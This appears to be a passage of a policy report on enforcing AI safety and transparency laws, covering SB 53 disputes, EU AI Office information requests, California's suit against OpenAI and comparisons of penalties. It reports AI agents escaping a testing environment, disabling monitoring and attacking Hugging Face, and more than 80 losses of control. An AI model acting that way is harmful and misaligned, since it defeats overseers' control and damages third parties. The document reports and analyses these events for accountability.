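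A court would first have to decide what the framework meant. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups that sponsored SB 53, read the documents and found no ambiguity. If there is some, it is hard to predict whom it would help, because under SB 53 the company that could be punished also wrote the rule. Judges often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but they are also reluctant to punish anyone for breaking a rule that has two reasonable readings.

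The timing of the clarification counts against OpenAI. The Midas Project argued that the company should have clarified any unclear rules before the release. A sentence in a system card can explain what a framework already means, but if it changed the meaning, it would be a poor substitute for the published, justified revision that SB 53 requires.

The second question is whether the model lacked autonomy. OpenAI has no definitive test for autonomy, so it relied on tests of related abilities and on the judgment of its own experts, including an internal safety advisory group. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped the rankings for completing tasks independently. That is a reason to doubt OpenAI's conclusion, but a high ranking doesn't prove that a model has the level of autonomy the framework describes.

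SB 53 excuses a false statement that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. This makes OpenAI's position safer if it was wrong about its framework when it said it had complied, but the defence doesn't apply to the separate duty to follow the framework.

Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The accusation led to no public ruling that month, so other developers still did not know how strictly the state would interpret their frameworks. California sued OpenAI nine months later over a different matter.

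### The AI Office's first requests for information

In August 2026, within a month of gaining its enforcement powers, the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. According to Mondaq, one set covered safety, security, independent testing and the monitoring of models already on the market. The Commission didn't name the recipients, but its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models.

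The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a training data summary and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. They had to explain how they follow EU copyright law and supply the missing summaries, which are the largest known group of missing documents under any of these laws. Some of the companies may not be late, because a provider whose models all reached the EU market before 2 August 2025 has until August 2027 to publish. The rest were up to a year late.

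Mondaq dates these requests 29 August, while Mätzler dates them 24 August. The earlier date is more likely because Mätzler deals with the requests as a practitioner and 29 August was a Saturday.

The second conflict is over whether a company may ignore a request. Mondaq calls the requests legally binding, but Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". That sounds like a milder instrument described in the same Mondaq article. For certain AI systems, as opposed to models, the AI Office can send a "simple" request that a company needn't answer, although the company can be fined for a misleading reply.

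The title of a "simple" request probably matters less than the article of the Act it relies on. Each request must state its legal basis, so the recipient can check. Requests to model providers come under Article 91, and Mondaq lists ignoring one among the acts that can lead to a fine, so a company would be unwise to treat a "simple" request as optional.

If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can test the model itself, require the provider to correct the problem and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. It can also learn about problems from downstream providers, who have a legal right to complain that a developer has broken its duties, for instance by withholding technical documentation. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has set up a channel for these complaints and tools for whistleblowers and the public, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support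 its testing of models.

Mätzler also says that the AI Office was very cooperative before August but now expects providers to have worked out whether their models are covered, written their documents and, where necessary, appointed a representative in the EU. A company that took the informal period to mean that the duties were optional has lost the benefit of that period.

### California's suit against OpenAI

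California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over an attack its AI agents carried out in July. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of agents running on experimental models escaped OpenAI's testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, for about two and a half days. OpenAI learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face.

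Bonta had announced a formal investigation of the attack in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of that month. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) adds that his office was separately monitoring whether the wider AI industry complies with California laws. Fifteen states had also demanded an account of the attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

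The suit does not appear to rely on SB 53. The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance. Its opening paragraphs don't mention SB 53, and neither does the summary of the state's two claims in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

The state could still use SB 53 in its unfair competition claim, even though it brought no separate claim under it. The Unfair Competition Law covers business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and California plaintiffs often use the word "unlawful" to bring in a breach of another statute. The state alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies. If those policies were in the company's published safety framework, breaking them would also violate SB 53.

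Bonta's office has not explained its choice of laws, but there are good reasons for it. SB 53's main duties at release depend on a developer making a model available to others, and at least one of the models in the attack was unreleased, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The law bans false statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a large developer follows its framework, so the state would have had to show that OpenAI's assurances about its testing concerned one of those subjects. SB 53 also provides for fines, while the state is seeking court orders requiring secure testing environments and monitoring, as well as any profits the company made from the alleged misconduct.

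Transparency is still central to the case. The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, as CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) also reports. OpenAI had told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but, according to the state, refused to give details of all of them. IBTimes UK cautions against reading these self-reported losses of control as 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

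In response to California's lawsuit, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the state was singling out one company for a problem that every major AI developer has found. He cited the detailed technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published since July (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

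Both accounts could be partly true. A company can publish a long report on one attack and still withhold the records of 80 other incidents. Relying on publication also has a weakness, because the company chooses what to release. Bonta's office could read everything OpenAI published about the July attack, but it needed a subpoena to ask about the rest, and then went to court complaining that the answers were inadequate. The European Commission can respond more directly, by fining a model provider that gives the AI Office an incomplete reply.

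That same month, four nonprofit groups brought a broader suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the same law that Bonta used and seeks a court order rather than money. Its introduction draws largely on the companies' own warnings, including a passage in Anthropic's filing for its share offering about how much harm an AI catastrophe could cause.

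### What a breach can cost

The EU's maximum fine grows with the size of the company, while California's doesn't. The Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of $50 billion, the EU maximum is

0.03 × $50 billion = $1.5 billion.

SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so the state would have to prove at least 1,500 violations to reach $1.5 billion. A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes.

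California's Unfair Competition Law allows far less for each violation but may allow many more violations. In the OpenAI case, the state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each one, a figure that Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* also gives. There are two named defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the penalty would be

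80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

If the court instead counted one violation for each of a million customers who had relied on a misleading statement, the same formula would give $5 billion, so the total would depend much more on how the court counted violations than on the $2,500.

| Law | Maximum penalty | For one violation, with $1 billion turnover | For one violation, with $50 billion turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
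| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $30 million | $1.5 billion |
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | $1 million |
| California, Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation for each defendant | $2,500 | $2,500 |

These penalties are maximums. The Commission has to consider the nature, gravity and duration of a breach, so a training data summary that arrived a few weeks late would be unlikely to lead to a fine of 3% of turnover. Under SB 53, the penalty also depends on how serious the violation was. Nolan, writing about GPT-5.3-Codex, expected that a long or severe breach could cost millions of dollars.

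Even so, SB 53's maximum penalty is too low to make a large company delay a release. The developer with $50 billion in turnover would take in about $3 billion in 22 days, the gap between Google's model release and its safety report in 2025. If a new model accounted for only 0.1% of that, releasing it 22 days before its report was ready would bring in $3 million, three times the maximum for a single violation. A court that treated each late day as a separate violation could impose up to $22 million, which might be enough to delay a minor model but hardly a flagship.

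A company may fear the other consequences of a lawsuit more than the fine. A lawsuit forces it to hand over documents, and a judgment that it broke a safety law could alarm its customers and investors. California has also prepared to bring more cases. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) reports that Bonta announced plans in 2025 to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's new AI laws.

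### Whether public embarrassment is enough

Some opponents of legal duties argue that bad publicity already makes companies publish. The Gemini case lends this some support. Google published its card a week after Fortune's critical article, mentioned outside testers 12 days after that, and named the UK institute after 60 lawmakers complained. OpenAI likewise responded to criticism of the July attack. On 16 September 2026, it published a framework for disclosing such incidents and promised to favour transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*.

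Publicity may not have caused all of this. A week before the article appeared, Google had told Fortune that its report was "forthcoming", so it might have published the card on the same day without any criticism. The clearest effect seems to be that Google named a government tester, but it did so only after people had been using Gemini 2.5 Pro for 157 days.

Publicity also failed to get some reports published. OpenAI was criticized for its late Deep Research system card in February 2025, and two months later it released GPT-4.1 without a report and publicly explained why it believed it didn't owe one. A company that believes it has a respectable reason not to publish can give that reason and wait for public attention to fade.

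The strongest evidence against relying on bad publicity comes from companies that few journalists follow. More than 30 of them had published no training data summary by August 2026, and the reports of the AI Office's requests don't name them. Bad publicity can't work on a company if nobody knows its document is missing. It works best on firms like Google and OpenAI, whose products are famous and whose model cards reporters read.

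But the same 30 companies also complicate the case for legal duties. The duty to publish a summary had applied to new models for a year, and these companies had neither published one nor joined the informal talks. The Commission had no power to fine them during that year, and a legal duty without a penalty seems to have influenced them little more than a promise would have. The replies to the AI Office's requests will be a much better test of legal duties, because they are the first that companies have had to write under the threat of a fine.

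### Whether legal duties make frameworks vaguer

SB 53 makes a company's published framework binding, which gives the company a reason to promise less. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, for example, OpenAI's defence depended on a condition in its framework that it admitted was ambiguous. If the framework had plainly required the extra safeguards for every model with high cyber ability, OpenAI would not have had that defence. Other developers' lawyers could conclude that ambiguous commitments carry less legal risk than plain ones.

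OpenAI would have avoided the dispute if its framework had stated clearly that both cyber ability and autonomy were necessary. That wording would have been more precise, but it would also have promised less. A company worried about SB 53 may therefore narrow its commitments without making them vaguer, and readers would at least know which commitments it had dropped.

Companies were also weakening their frameworks before any such law existed. In April 2025, five months before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it would assess before release. It also said it would consider releasing a model with a "critical" level of risk if a competitor had already released a similar one. Competition explains such a change better than fear of a California fine does. Kahn and Nolan found that some experts were alarmed by the revision, while others were pleased that the rules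 for a release had become clearer.

The small penalty is another reason for doubt. A company with $50 billion in turnover gains little by rewriting its safety framework to avoid a $1 million fine. It has more to fear from suits over misleading statements, and those could make companies more guarded in everything they publish. The Associated Press reports that Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own disclosures that its agents had disabled monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. The nonprofit groups similarly cited the companies' warnings about catastrophe. A lawyer who read either complaint might well advise a client to write fewer frank reports.

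Silence would not have protected OpenAI, however, since the state also complains of the company's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations". The safest course under both SB 53 and the Unfair Competition Law is to make specific, true statements and keep records that prove them. One disputed framework and two undecided lawsuits are too little evidence to judge whether companies will do that or switch to vaguer phrases like "where appropriate". A proper test would compare the revisions companies made before and after SB 53 took effect, and compare large developers with smaller ones that the law doesn't require to have a framework.
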